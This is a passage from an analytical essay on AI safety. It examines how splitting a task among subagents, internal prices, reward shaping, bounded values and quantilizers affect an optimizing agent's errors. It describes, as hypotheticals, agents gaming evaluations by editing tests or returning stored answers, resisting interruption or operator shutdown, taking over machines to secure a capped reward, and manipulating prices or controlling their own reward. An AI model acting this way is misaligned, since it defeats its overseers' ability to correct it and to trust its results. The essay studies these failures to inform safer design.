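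If the agent instead compares ten complete plans without exchanging parts between them, each plan's total still contains five errors, whose sum has a standard deviation of √5, or about 2.24. The highest of the ten totals is then too high by only about 3.4 on average.

| How the agent chooses | Combinations within reach | Average overestimate |
|---|---|---|
| Best of ten undivided plans | 10 | 3.4 |
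| Best of ten options for each of five subtasks | 100,000 | 7.7 |
| Best of ten plans built that way | 1,000,000 | 9.7 |

The agent can get either of the first two results from the same fifty estimates, arranged in a grid of ten rows and five columns where each row is a complete plan. Without splitting, the agent picks the row with the highest total, while with splitting it picks the highest number in each column. Splitting lets the search choose among 100,000 combinations instead of ten, including the one where all five errors are as favourable as possible, though it adds no error to any plan. The overestimate would be about 9.8 if the 100,000 plans had fully independent errors, but it is lower here because the combinations share parts.

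All the options are equally good, so the agent can't choose a worse one, and the inflated forecast does no harm by itself. It does harm when someone relies on it, for example by preferring this plan to one that needs fewer resources and has a more accurate estimate. The Bayesian correction works here as it does for a single choice, if the agent applies it to each estimate before adding them up.

When the options differ in true value, splitting the task also leads to a better plan. Suppose their true values also vary with a standard deviation of one. The best of ten undivided plans is then about 2.4 better than average, while choosing separately for each subtask gives a plan about 5.4 better than average. In both cases the agent expects twice the improvement it gets, so splitting increases the shortfall as well as the true value of the plan.

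That calculation assumes that the value of a plan is the sum of the values of its parts. Splitting a task causes real losses when the subtasks have side effects on each other. Suppose the best edit for each of the five components keeps 4 gigabytes of data in memory, on a machine with 16 gigabytes. The agent times each edit alone and correctly finds that it saves time. Together the edits need 20 gigabytes, so the memory overflows and the program runs slower than before. Correcting the five estimates for noise wouldn't help, because each was accurate.

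The agent could look for such conflicts by timing pairs of edits, but timing all 1,000 pairs across the five components would take about a week. It would still miss this problem, because any two of the edits fit in memory together. Timing the assembled program takes ten minutes and reveals the slowdown, but not which edit to remove.

### Limited time and familiar methods

In some of Demski and Garrabrant's examples, a sub-agent goes to extremes, such as one that only wants to make money and proposes plans that would destroy the world to make more of it. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objects in a comment on *Subsystem Alignment* that such examples assume sub-agents with long-term goals. When he writes a post, he just aims to write a good one, without thinking about how it serves his other goals or checking every word again and again. An agent could similarly pursue a subgoal for a limited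 time, with a restricted set of actions, or using only normal strategies.

Such limits would rule out many disasters. They would also reduce overestimates if the agent considered fewer options as a result. But they would not help with the robot, because walking to the nearest door is the quickest and most ordinary way to leave a room. They also would not stop an agent from overloading a machine's memory with five conventional edits.

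Shah adds that he would probably judge an unusual writing strategy by his overall goals. He can do this because he has those goals in mind, even if he rarely consults them. A helper program cannot do the same if its only measure of success is the parser's running time. Its designer would have to give it both the wider goal and a way to recognise an unusual strategy.

Another commenter notes that engineers often restrict the output of misaligned components. If a component can only choose which items to show a user, it can't do much damage even if it is very intelligent. A reply points out that the problem comes from the designer's inability to pass the full objective to the component, not from the component's intelligence. Restricting output is still worthwhile, but it only limits the damage, since the recommender systems in the formal models could only choose items and still chose badly.

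A designer can also let the main agent manage its subagents. A managed subagent works within a set domain, and the main agent can change its goal or stop it. An unmanaged subagent can pursue its goal by any means and may resist interruption. If another edit makes the parser's speed unimportant, the main agent can cancel a managed subagent's work on it, but only if it notices the change. Management can also make subagents less useful, because rules that block a few harmful strategies may block many good ones. The main agent could instead rely on subagents whose own aims make them cooperate, but it would need a way to identify them.

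### Do instrumental goals protect each other?

In *Instrumental Goals Are A Different And Friendlier Kind Of Thing*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) argue that a goal pursued for the sake of another goal is naturally less dangerous than an ultimate goal. In their example, someone who wants only to bake a chocolate cake doesn't care if the oven melts once the cake is done. But while shopping for cocoa powder, they care about the oven, the eggs and the milk because they still need them. The goal of getting cocoa comes with an implicit constraint not to make the other steps harder.

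The constraint is broader in a restaurant. A chef who bakes a cake for the sake of the restaurant doesn't know what customers will order tomorrow, so the chef avoids wasting anything that might be useful for other dishes. It also helps to put the eggs back where the other chefs can find them. Wentworth and Lorell think this behavior resembles *corrigibility*, the disposition of an AI system to accept correction and shutdown. They suggest that a safe agent might need no ultimate goal, only goals constrained in this way.

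Their account fits someone who keeps the cake in mind while buying the cocoa, but a subtask in an AI agent may have only its local measure of success. In the robot's case, the missing constraint is the pair of door values, −2 and −6. The Exit subtask serves the whole task if it has these values, but being a subtask doesn't supply them. Dietterich's discussion of the remedy showed that finding them can use up the time that splitting the task was supposed to save.

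Comments on the post suggest two ways to supply the constraint. An agent could check each action against its main goal before acting. This requires a main goal, and it takes much more checking when many subtasks act at once, because the agent has to check combinations of actions. Alternatively, the agent could limit every subtask to local, reversible changes. The commenter who draws this distinction expects constraints to be "either brittle or crippling", meaning that they will be weak enough for a subtask to get around or so strong that they prevent normal work. Another commenter suggests that the agent could set internal prices on shared resources, which would let a subtask obstruct others when the benefit justified it.

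The benefit sometimes justifies obstructing other subtasks. In one commenter's counterexample, a head chef closes the restaurant for renovation, which makes every other chef's job impossible for a while. A rule against such obstruction would forbid the closure, even though the restaurant may be better off in the long run.

It is also unclear how far the protection extends. The chefs look after each other's interests because they share a goal, and as another commenter observes, the rules that keep a kitchen usable for them don't make it liveable for cockroaches. Wentworth and Lorell hope that many different goals need the same resources, so an agent that left them available would avoid harming most other agents. Critics reply that this fails in conflicts such as wars, where each side tries to obstruct the other. The argument is stronger within a single agent that has no such conflicts. There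 it describes well what a well-designed subtask would take into account, though the designer must still work out how to include it.

### A slow test against reality

In *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern argues that a system can use unreliable local measures if a slower and more reliable test eventually corrects them. For example, a company may reward its staff for increasing daily users, but it goes bankrupt if the increase never leads to profit. Gwern describes such systems as having a fast inner measure, which guides most of the learning, and a slow outer one, which is hard to cheat.

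The outer measure alone provides too little information to guide an agent's choices. A business that learned only whether it had gone bankrupt would have one yes-or-no answer to judge millions of decisions by. It couldn't tell whether it had failed because of a bad accountant, the wrong city or a new regulation.

Gwern's main example from AI is a 2018 DeepMind project in which teams of agents played capture the flag in a video game. Learning from wins and losses alone would have been extremely slow, so each agent also learned from points it earned during a match. An agent could collect many points while neglecting its team and lose. The researchers therefore trained a population of 30 agents and, after each set of matches, replaced the less successful ones with copies of the better ones, altering the copies' internal rewards among other things. Over time, the results of matches influenced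 how much each agent valued different events in the game.

The method suited this game because the researchers could run many matches, copy successful agents and tolerate losses. Companies lack some of these advantages. Gwern notes that a successful company can't copy itself accurately, so bankruptcies do little to make the remaining companies more efficient, and that a large company such as Sears can take decades to fail.

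A programming agent is in a better position because it can run the whole program after each change, which would reveal both the overloaded memory and the wasted work on the parser. The robot could likewise compare complete journeys and learn to use the upper door. Testing the whole result is the only one of the three proposals that detects harmful side effects without anyone predicting them.

Judging an edit by how the whole program performs still depends on the quality of that outer test. If the agent runs the program on the benchmark, an edit that makes it return stored answers will pass. If the agent runs it on customers' data, the edit will fail, but only after customers have received wrong answers. A slow test also can't reverse permanent damage, such as the loss of the only copy of a file.

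### Delegation as a principal-agent problem

In economics, a *principal-agent problem* arises when one party, the principal, delegates work to another, the agent, who has different interests and knows things the principal doesn't. An employer who can't see how hard an employee works has this problem. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) applies the idea to AI systems in which a supervisor agent gives subtasks to other agents and combines their answers.

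Rauba and colleagues note that a sub-agent may have read documents that its supervisor hasn't, that its internal parameters are hard to interpret, and that it may reveal little of its reasoning. Economists distinguish hidden information, such as whether a used car is defective, from hidden action, such as how hard an employee works. Rauba and colleagues argue that AI supervisors face both, and they call the resulting gap between what the principal wanted and what the system does *agency loss*.

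In their example of hidden action, a mine owner can't see whether a miner works hard. A find is worth either $2,000 or $500, and the chance of the larger find is two thirds if the miner works hard and one third otherwise. With a fixed wage, the miner has no reason to work hard, so the owner pays nothing and expects $1,000. With a $100 bonus for the larger find, the miner works hard and the owner expects about $1,433.

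The bonus works because the miner wants money and can't fake gold. Either condition may fail for an AI sub-agent. A language model that doesn't learn between tasks won't change its behaviour because of a reward it receives afterwards, although a developer could use such rewards in training or to choose between models. A programming sub-agent might also be able to fake its results by editing the tests, in which case rewarding results strengthens the incentive to cheat.

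In their position paper, Rauba and colleagues base their case for treating sub-agents as having conflicting goals partly on simulated situations, such as one in which a model learns that its operators plan to replace it. Their framework is most useful where sub-agents do have such goals. The two-room robot had no conflicting goals and concealed nothing, so removing every conflict of interest would not guarantee that subtasks fit together.

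Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, make a stronger claim. They claim to prove that *reward hacking*, or gaming the evaluation, gets worse "structurally and without bound" as an agent gains more tools. Their model adapts a 1991 result by the economists Holmström and Milgrom, who showed that workers with several duties shift their effort towards the ones that the employer can measure. It has five assumptions:

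- The quality of the agent's work has several dimensions, such as speed and readability.
- The evaluation covers only some of them.
- The agent responds to the evaluation.
- The agent has a limited amount of effort to divide among the dimensions.
- With T tools, there are at least T + αT(T − 1)/2 dimensions of quality, where α is the fraction of pairs of tools that interact.

Let w be a dimension's importance to the designer, r its weight in the evaluation, and λ a number between 0 and 1 that measures how far the evaluation, rather than the designer's goal, drives the agent. The agent gives weight λr + (1 − λ)w to a dimension the evaluation covers, but only (1 − λ)w to one it omits. The agent therefore tends to put too little effort into the omitted dimensions.

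The last assumption makes the number of dimensions grow with the square of the number of tools. Wang and Huang also assume that the evaluation budget grows more slowly than that, because developers don't have the resources to test every pair of tools. The share of dimensions evaluated then falls towards zero. For example, if every pair interacts and developers can run five checks per tool, they cover 50 of 55 dimensions with 10 tools, but only 500 of 5,050 with 100 tools.

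Falling coverage does not imply unlimited harm, however. Their proof relies on distortion always growing as coverage falls, but the earlier proposition it cites shows only that incomplete evaluation is worse than the ideal, not that less coverage is always worse than more. In a simple case of their model, the loss rises and then falls as coverage shrinks. This case assumes that all dimensions matter equally, the quality of each is the square root of the effort spent on it, r equals w, and λ is one half. With five checks per tool, the agent loses 1.1 per cent of the achievable value with 10 tools, 3.5 per cent with 100, and 0.5 per cent with 1,000. The loss eventually falls because an evaluation that covers very little also diverts very little effort.

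The result is much closer to their claim if the agent responds only to the evaluation (λ = 1), a case they exclude. In the same example, the loss then rises from about 5 per cent to 69 and then 90 per cent. The danger of adding tools therefore depends heavily on how much of the designer's goal the agent has adopted, which the five assumptions do not specify.

Wang and Huang also argue that a single score for the whole task can't replace separate checks, because one number carries little information about many dimensions. A single score does make failures hard to diagnose, but it needn't distort the agent's effort. If the score accurately measured everything the designer cared about, an agent that maximised it would have no reason to neglect any of it. Such a score may not exist in practice, but for speed alone, the running time of the complete program comes close, and it includes the effects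 of every interaction between edits.

The paper acknowledges that its result is weaker when dimensions are correlated, since work on a covered dimension may then improve an uncovered one. It models one designer and one agent, and leaves systems of several agents to future work. It also proposes a direct test of giving the same AI model larger and larger sets of tools to see whether its work gets worse in ways the evaluation doesn't measure.

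## Internal prices, and what a limit on them does

The five edits that overloaded the machine's memory each saved time when tested separately, but the tests ignored memory use. The agent could have avoided the overload by putting an *internal price* on memory. An internal price is a number that an agent assigns to a resource, or to a subtask's result, so that it can decide on each part of a plan separately.

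Suppose the edits save 12, 10, 8, 6 and 3 seconds, and each needs 4 of the machine's 16 gigabytes. The agent sets a price of one second per gigabyte, so the charge for each edit is 4 seconds, and it makes an edit only if the saving exceeds the charge. It rejects the edit that saves 3 seconds and makes the other four, which fill the memory exactly. The agent can decide on each edit without looking at the others.

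It can find the price by trial. It starts at zero, raises the price while demand from the subtasks exceeds 16 gigabytes, and lowers it if memory is unused. Here, any price between 0.75 and 1.5 seconds per gigabyte works.

### The multiplier of a shared resource

In mathematics this price is a *Lagrange multiplier*. Suppose n subtasks share an amount B of some resource, and subtask i produces value vᵢ(xᵢ) from its share xᵢ. The agent wants the largest total value with shares that add up to B. It can look for it by maximising

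v₁(x₁) + … + vₙ(xₙ) − λ(x₁ + … + xₙ − B),

where λ is the price of one unit. For any given λ, this splits into n separate problems, in which each subtask maximises vᵢ(xᵢ) − λxᵢ. The agent then adjusts λ until the shares add up to B. At that point one more small unit is worth λ to every subtask that uses the resource, so moving a unit from one subtask to another gains nothing.

For example, suppose three subtasks share 100 hours, and each produces value equal to the square root of its hours. At a price of about 0.087 per hour, each subtask does best with a third of the time, and the total value is 17.3. The price is also roughly the value a 101st hour would add.

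Wentworth and Lorell argue that a subgoal carries implicit constraints not to obstruct other subgoals, and they propose a research programme to make those constraints explicit. They would pick a class of optimisation problems, break it into subtasks, and spell out what each subtask must respect. The answer is already known for problems where subtasks share a limited resource. Each subtask must subtract λ for every unit it uses, and λ is all it needs to know about the other subtasks' demand for the resource.

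The method is exact if returns diminish, meaning that each extra unit adds no more than the one before. It can fail when options are indivisible. Suppose the machine has only 10 gigabytes, and there is a sixth edit that needs 2 gigabytes and saves 1 second. The best plan combines this small edit with the two that save the most, for a total of 23 seconds. But the small edit is worth making only if the price is at most 0.5 seconds per gigabyte, and at that price all the other edits are worth making too, so together they exceed the memory limit. A price high enough to prevent this leaves 2 gigabytes idle and saves 22 seconds. The loss is only 1 second here, and an agent could recover it by checking whether any edit fits in the leftover memory.

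A price also describes only small changes. If the agent with 100 hours loses 50 of them, multiplying by the price gives a loss of 4.3, but the true loss is 5.1, because the remaining hours become more valuable as they get scarcer. Another agent could have the same price and lose exactly 4.3, if its returns stayed constant. *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets* makes a similar point with two traders who exchange peppers and mushrooms. Whether the pair accepts a large trade depends on how much each holds, which nobody can work out from the market's prices. An agent that wants to cancel a whole subtask therefore has to recalculate the plan.

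### An internal free market

A commenter on Wentworth and Lorell's post suggests running an entire AI system this way. The commenter imagines an AI that controls many robots but can't plan all their movements together. The AI would set up an internal "free market" with prices for iron ore, robot-hours and everything else it uses. Then it would go through its decisions one at a time, looking for changes that would be profitable at current prices and updating the prices as it went.

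The commenter compares this with charging for space inside a company. A couch that occupies 4 of a warehouse's 4,000 square metres would bear 0.1 per cent of the upkeep. The commenter claims that firms rarely charge this way and that doing so greatly improves their decisions. However, a share of the upkeep isn't a Lagrange multiplier, so an agent that copied this rule would misprice space. If the warehouse is half empty, one more couch displaces nothing, so the right charge is close to zero, and charging for upkeep would turn away couches worth storing. When the warehouse is full, the right charge could be much higher than the couch's share of the upkeep.

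The commenter guesses that some theorem makes the best solution of a complex allocation problem equivalent to a system of prices. A reply confirms this under two assumptions: more of a good is never worse, and one participant's demand doesn't depend on what others have. The reply uses *duality*, which turns the problem of allocating resources into one of pricing them, and two theorems of welfare economics. The first is that a market in which supply equals demand is efficient, so nobody can gain without somebody else losing. The second is that suitable prices and starting endowments can support any efficient outcome. The reply omits diminishing returns, which the second theorem and the duality argument require in some form. The 10-gigabyte machine meets both stated assumptions, but no price leads to the best plan.

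Efficiency also depends on whose values the market serves. In *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*, Szentes (2024) applies the first theorem to an economy in which machines build other machines. He notes that market prices can lead even badly misaligned, self-interested participants to an efficient allocation, and shows as a benchmark that the same holds for an economy of AI systems if humans can precisely understand and predict every one of them. This condition is demanding, and it matters even inside one agent if the agent hands work to a language model whose judgements nobody can check.

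The commenter's market avoids some of the difficulty because the AI runs it as a calculation, with no separate traders to hide information or bargain for a larger share. But the market still allocates resources by the agent's value estimates. If the agent rates an edit at 7 seconds saved when it saves only 3, the market gives the memory to that edit over a correctly rated one that saves 6. This misallocation is another case of the optimizer's curse, and it happens even when the market works as designed.

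### Demands that depend on each other

Later replies test the assumption of independent demand. In one, a rich buyer wants a luxury handbag only while it is exclusive, and a poorer buyer wants one only while the rich buyer has it. The rich buyer gets a bag, and the poorer buyer copies. The rich buyer then loses interest, and so does the poorer one. The bag is exclusive again and the cycle restarts, so the price never settles.

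There can also be several stable outcomes. If a social media site is worth more when more people use it, everyone could settle on either of two sites. Similarly, suppose two components of a program exchange data, and each would save 5 seconds if both switched to a new format, but a component that switches alone loses 3 seconds converting between formats. Neither component will switch first, whatever the price of memory or processor time, so the agent stays with the slow format even though all its estimates are correct.

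Even in such cases, there is always a best plan among a finite number. One reply's conclusion that the allocation problem may have no solution or many is true of the market equilibrium. In the format example, the best plan is for both components to switch. An agent that knows about the dependence can make the joint switch a single subtask and price that. An agent that doesn't know can't discover the dependence from the prices, because each component's estimate for switching alone is a loss.

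### Side effects without a price

A subtask can use up something the agent hasn't priced. In the commenter's market this isn't a serious problem, because the AI can create a price for anything, including permits to pollute, make noise or emit heat. The commenter assumes that the AI understands its whole situation, even if it can't consider everything at once, and so will notice and price any important new side effect.

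Another participant in the discussion mostly agrees but doubts that pricing is always easiest. If people respond to an AI's actions in complex and chaotic ways, calculating a charge for damage to its reputation may be intractable. It could be better to stay within cautious limits and examine each exception separately. The two approaches can be combined, with prices for memory and processor time and a rule against deleting customers' files.

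The doubt about whether an agent will notice what it should price seems more serious. The programming agent overlooked the memory because it tested the edits one at a time, not because the memory was hard to price. Readability also has a price of zero because the benchmark omits it, so the subtasks will use it up, as in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model.

For some side effects, the agent may have no usable measure to apply the price to. *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, a post from May 2026, places Wentworth and Lorell's proposal among attempts to limit an AI's impact. It objects that measures of impact can't separate good advice from manipulation, since even plain facts can change what a person wants. A price on each change in people's goals would penalize honest explanation as much as brainwashing. The post reviews several other definitions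 and finds none that separates the two in a way its author could build into an AI. Adjusting the price won't solve this problem until someone finds such a definition.

### Bonuses that the agent has to repay

The prices so far were charges for using something up. An agent can also attach a price to a result, as a bonus for reaching a useful intermediate state. Designers of reinforcement learning systems often add such bonuses because an agent rewarded only at the final goal may wander for a long time before it learns anything.

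An agent can sometimes earn more by collecting a fixed bonus repeatedly than by reaching the goal. Suppose it gets 1 point each time it reaches a waypoint and 5 points for the goal, where the task ends. It discounts rewards by a factor of 0.99 per step, so a point at step 10 is worth 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.90, at the start. If the agent reaches the waypoint at step 10 and the goal at step 30, it earns about 0.90 + 3.70 = 4.6. If it returns to the waypoint every 10 steps forever, it earns about 9.5, so the best policy is never to reach the goal. The incentive to loop is even stronger for a more patient agent. With a discount factor of 0.999, the loop is worth about 99.

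The computer scientists Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proposed a remedy in 1999, known as *potential-based shaping*. The designer assigns each state s a number Φ(s), its *potential*. On every move from s to s′ the agent receives, in addition to its ordinary reward,

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount factor. It earns the potential of the state it enters and repays the potential of the state it leaves.

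If the waypoint has a potential of 1 and every other state has a potential of 0, the agent receives 0.90 in present value for arriving at step 10 and loses 0.90 when it leaves, so the visit adds nothing. Going round the loop forever also yields nothing, while the route to the goal yields 3.70. The agent gains nothing by staying at the waypoint either, because it then loses 0.01 at every step, and the present value of those losses adds up to the 0.90 it received.

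The same cancellation happens with any potentials. When the agent adds up the discounted payments over T steps, each state it passes through appears once as income and once as repayment. Only the two ends remain:

γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

The starting state is the same for every plan, and the other term shrinks to zero over a long enough run if the potential is bounded. If the task can end, the final state must have a potential of zero. Ng, Harada and Russell proved that shaping of this form leaves the best policies unchanged. They also proved that any bonus without this form changes which policy is best in at least one environment.

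This makes a wrong potential much less harmful than a wrong bonus. The agent may learn slowly because it keeps visiting a useless waypoint, but it has no lasting reason to stay there. If the potential is right, so that Φ(s) equals the most reward the agent can still earn from s, the agent can choose well by looking one move ahead. The values of −2 and −6 that Dietterich gave the robot's two doors are potentials of this kind, because they measure the reward that remains beyond each door.

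A real agent may stop before later deductions have cancelled all of its shaping reward. If it plans only ten steps ahead, it counts the 0.90 for reaching the waypoint but not the later deduction, so it would pass up a real reward of 0.8 at step 10. If every potential lies between 0 and 1, shaping can change the comparison between two plans from the same state by at most 1 point, however long they are. Without a bound, the remaining shaping reward may not even shrink with time. A potential that rises by 2 per cent at each step grows faster than a 1 per cent discount reduces it, so the agent can keep gaining shaping reward by moving to states with higher potential.

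Shaping preserves the reward the designer wrote down, including its faults. If returning stored answers earns the 5 points, an agent with perfect potentials will discover this sooner.

### Dividing 100 hours by estimated prices

Potential-based shaping cancels the internal price of an intermediate result over time, but an agent also has to choose between subtasks that compete for its time. When it makes that choice, a limit on the prices can reduce the damage from a wrong estimate.

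In the earlier example, three equally valuable subtasks share 100 hours, and each is worth the square root of the hours spent on it. Suppose the agent estimates their prices as 1.3, 1.0 and 0.9. If it treats each price as a constant amount earned per hour, it spends all 100 hours on the first subtask, because that one has the highest price. This plan is actually worth 10, while an even division would be worth 17.3, so the agent loses more than 40 per cent of the achievable value by overestimating one price by 30 per cent.

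A *bounded price* limits this in one of two ways. The agent can cap the price so that it stays within a fixed range. With a cap of 1.0, the first two subtasks tie, and the agent gets 14.1 if it splits the hours evenly between them. But it could also break the tie by giving all the hours to the first subtask, and then the cap would make no difference.

Alternatively, the agent can value each additional hour on a subtask less than the one before. Suppose it values h hours on a subtask at the estimated price times √h. To maximise the total, it divides the hours in proportion to the squares of the estimated prices, which gives about 48, 29 and 23 hours. The true value of this split is 17.1, very close to the best possible. The agent still favours the first subtask because of the wrong estimate, but each hour there lowers the value it assigns to the next, so it soon values an hour on the other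 subtasks as highly.

Levelling works less well against a large error. If the agent estimates the first price at 13 instead of 1.3, it gives that subtask almost 99 hours, and the true value falls to 11.4. Combining levelling with the cap gives a true value of 17.3 with either estimate, because the cap limits the size of the error and levelling limits how much time the agent gives to the subtask with the highest estimated price.

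| How the agent values hours | True value, first price 1.3 | True value, first price 13 | True value if prices of 1.3, 1.0 and 0.9 are right and constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant prices | 10 | 10 | 130 |
| Constant prices capped at 1.0, ties split evenly | 14.1 | 14.1 | 115 |
| Levelling | 17.1 | 11.4 | 112 |
| Levelling and cap | 17.3 | 17.3 | 108 |

A bound helps when the agent would otherwise be too confident, but the last column shows that it wastes effort when the confidence is justified. In that column, the first subtask really does produce 1.3 per hour, so the agent should give it all 100 hours. Levelling spreads the time over inferior subtasks and gets 112 instead of 130, and adding the cap lowers the result further.

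The agent needs to know that returns diminish, but not exactly how fast, so its result depends little on the square root fitting the true values in the first two columns. If the agent uses logarithms instead, it divides the hours in direct proportion to the prices and still gets 17.3 when the first price is 1.3.

Uncertainty alone wouldn't give the agent a reason to level off its prices, just as it gave the agent in Armstrong's example no reason to avoid the rewrite. The *AISC team report*, from a 2023 project on agents that optimise less than fully, similarly concludes that if an agent's beliefs about the true utility function are well calibrated, its designer has no reason to want it to do anything other than maximise expected utility. An agent that correctly expects diminishing returns will level off its prices because that is the best estimate. A separate bound is useful when the designer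 suspects that the agent's beliefs are badly calibrated, and its size should depend on how badly.

### The loss when value is logarithmic

If true value is logarithmic, there is an exact formula for what the agent loses through wrong prices. Let subtask j contribute cⱼ log xⱼ, where xⱼ is the time it gets and cⱼ is its importance. Write C for the sum of the importances, qⱼ = cⱼ/C for each subtask's share of the total importance, and fⱼ for its share of the time. Apart from a constant that depends on the budget, the total value is

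C (q₁ log f₁ + … + qₙ log fₙ).

It is highest when f = q, so the agent should divide its time in proportion to importance. If the agent has estimated importances instead, with shares q̂ⱼ, it will divide its time by those. Subtracting the value it gets from the best possible value gives the loss:

C (q₁ log(q₁/q̂₁) + … + qₙ log(qₙ/q̂ₙ)).

The sum in brackets is the *Kullback-Leibler divergence* of the true shares from the estimated ones, a measure developers also use when they train language models. It is zero when the shares match and positive otherwise. Doubling every price changes nothing, because only the relative prices affect the division.

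With natural logarithms, a divergence of D has the same effect as multiplying the whole budget by e^(−D). For three equally important subtasks with estimates of 1.3, 1.0 and 0.9, D is about 0.012, so the agent loses the equivalent of 1.2 hours out of 100. Small errors do little harm because the loss grows with their square. With many equally important subtasks and independent errors of around 20 per cent, the average loss is about 2 per cent of the budget.

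Large errors in either direction cause large losses. Underrating one of the three subtasks by a factor of 100 is equivalent to losing 68 of the agent's 100 hours. Overrating one by the same factor is equivalent to losing 86 hours, because it leaves very little time for the other two. If an estimate falls to zero, the loss is infinite, because the agent spends no time on that subtask and a logarithmic value makes every subtask indispensable.

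This is a reason to bound prices from below as well as from above. Suppose each of the three subtasks has a true importance of 1, and the agent keeps all its estimates between 0.5 and 2. The worst set of estimates in that range rates one subtask at 2 and the others at 0.5, which loses the agent the equivalent of about 21 hours. However, the lower limit can protect only subtasks on the agent's list, so it doesn't protect readability if nobody told the agent that readability matters.

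Levelling doesn't always prevent over-optimisation. Researchers have simulated this logarithmic model by drawing random budgets, ranking them by an agent's estimates and comparing the ranking with true value. When the estimates were typically wrong by a factor of about 2.7, higher-ranked budgets were better on average throughout the ranking. When they were typically wrong by a factor of about 20, true value rose with rank until roughly the top 5 per cent and then fell sharply, so an agent would have done better with a budget at the 95th percentile than with the one it ranked highest. The researchers expected that an agent with correct beliefs about the size of its errors would avoid this, though one with wrong beliefs might not.

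### What a bound leaves unsolved

A bound can't correct a price with the wrong sign. Suppose the third subtask does harm equal to the square root of its hours, but the agent still prices it at 0.9. With constant prices, the agent never works on it and gets 10 from the first subtask. With levelling, it spends 23 hours on the third subtask, and the total falls to 7.5. If the first subtask is the harmful one instead, constant prices give −10, while levelling gives 3.2 because most of the time goes elsewhere. Spreading effort therefore reduces the harm when the agent's highest-priced subtask is a bad one, but it also puts hours into bad subtasks that a maximiser would have ignored.

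False credit is a common way to get the sign wrong. If an edit breaks the timer and the agent caps the credit for any edit at 30 seconds, that edit gets 30 seconds of credit instead of an enormous number. If the edits that really save time save 20 seconds each, the one that broke the timer still has the highest estimate. A cap limits the credit a subtask can get but doesn't check whether the credit is correct. The worth scores in Eurisko, a discovery program from the early 1980s, had the same problem.

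Many small subtasks can also receive more hours together than one large subtask could. Suppose the agent levels each contribution but divides the first subtask into ten pieces, each priced at 1.3 times the square root of its own hours. The agent then plans to spend 90 hours on the pieces in total. If the pieces are parts of the same work, with a value equal to the square root of their combined hours, the plan is worth 13.9 instead of 17.1. With a hundred pieces it is worth 11.4, the same as when the first price was ten times too high.

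This can happen without anyone intending it, as when a language model lists a hundred variants of one idea. A helper program that receives credit for each completed subtask can get more credit by completing many tiny ones. The agent can set a limit for the whole group, but recognising which subtasks belong together requires knowledge about the work that the prices don't contain. Potentials have the same weakness, since a designer who adds a hundred of them, each between 0 and 1, can change a comparison by up to 100 points.

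A further objection to capping reward is that an agent that has reached the cap still has an incentive to make certain of it. If an agent with a maximum reward of 1 maximises expected reward and is 99 per cent sure of success, it can still gain by becoming 99.9 per cent sure. It might run the same tests thousands of times, take over more machines to run them on, or prevent its operators from interrupting it.

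A price on resources can stop some of this. Suppose each extra hour of testing halves the remaining chance of failure, starting from 1 per cent. The first hour is worth 0.005, the second 0.0025 and the third 0.00125. At a price of 0.001 per hour, the agent stops after the third, but without a price it never has a reason to stop. The price must cover everything the agent could use to increase its certainty, including things its designer wouldn't think of as resources, such as the operators' ability to switch it off. Developers can also bound the rewards they use in training. This limits what a model learns to pursue, but the trained agent may still form its own unbounded estimates.

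### Tying an agent to market prices

An agent's designer could also take prices from a real market instead of letting the agent set them. One proposal on an online forum modifies the paperclip maximiser, a thought experiment about an AI that turns all available matter into paperclips. The AI would instead have to make paperclips that cost one cent in the human economy. Killing everyone would no longer be a solution, because it would destroy that economy.

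A critic asks how the AI would determine the price. If it uses the most recent sale, it can keep the price at one cent by preventing further sales. Without a market there would be no oversupply and no fall in price, and production would be easier to plan. The AI could also buy up the supply or manipulate trading. The proposer answers that the market must be active, but the critic doubts that anyone could define an active market well enough, since the AI could create programs that trade with each other all day at exactly one cent.

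More fundamentally, the proposer wants to rule out any solution in which the AI takes full control of its own reward system. An AI that understands what rewards are for should be able to see that nobody could have wanted this. The proposer thinks "don't control your reward" would be easier to explain to an AI than a list of forbidden market abuses. That may be true, but recognising a trick as unintended doesn't remove an AI's reason to use it. The objective still has to exclude the trick, which requires a definition of control, and the AI can also follow the wording of that definition while violating its intent.

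A market price has an advantage over an internal one because other people's trades help set it, so the agent can't raise it just by revising its own estimates. This is the separation between a state and its feedback that Demski and Garrabrant recommended for the programming agent's timer. But that separation lasts only while the agent is a small participant. An agent that buys a few thousand paperclips learns something about what they are worth to others, but if it makes most of the trades, the price mostly reflects its own decisions. Somebody else would have to limit its share of the market, because an instruction to hit a price of one cent gives the agent no reason to stay small.

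## Designs that do not maximise the estimate

An agent that assigns bounded values still chooses the plan with the highest total estimate. Its designer could instead have it accept a plan that scores well, without searching for the one that scores best.

### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed one such design, the *quantilizer*, in a paper for a 2016 workshop. The announcement, MIRI's *New paper* (2015), describes it as a compromise between a human and a maximiser. To choose an edit for the slow program, a quantilizer would work as follows:

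1. Its designer supplies a *base distribution*, which gives the probability that a trusted source, such as a competent engineer, would make each possible edit.
2. The agent estimates the value of every edit and ranks them.
3. It keeps the top-ranked edits that together make up a fraction q of the base distribution's probability.
4. It picks one of these at random, in proportion to their base probabilities.

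With q = 1, the agent imitates the engineer, and as q approaches zero, it approaches maximising the estimate over the edits the engineer might make.

*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) restates Taylor's guarantee about the harm a quantilizer can do. Let D(a) be the probability of edit a under the base distribution and Q(a) its probability under the quantilizer. The edits that the quantilizer keeps have a total base probability of q, so it divides each one's probability by q to make them add up to 1. A kept edit therefore has Q(a) = D(a)/q, and a discarded edit has Q(a) = 0. An edit that straddles the cut-off gets the leftover probability, which is at most D(a)/q. So Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q for every edit.

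Now let c(a) be the harm that an edit does and the agent's estimate leaves out, and suppose that c(a) is never negative. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all edits gives

Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ D(a)c(a).

The left side is the quantilizer's expected harm, which is therefore at most 1/q times the expected harm of the base distribution.

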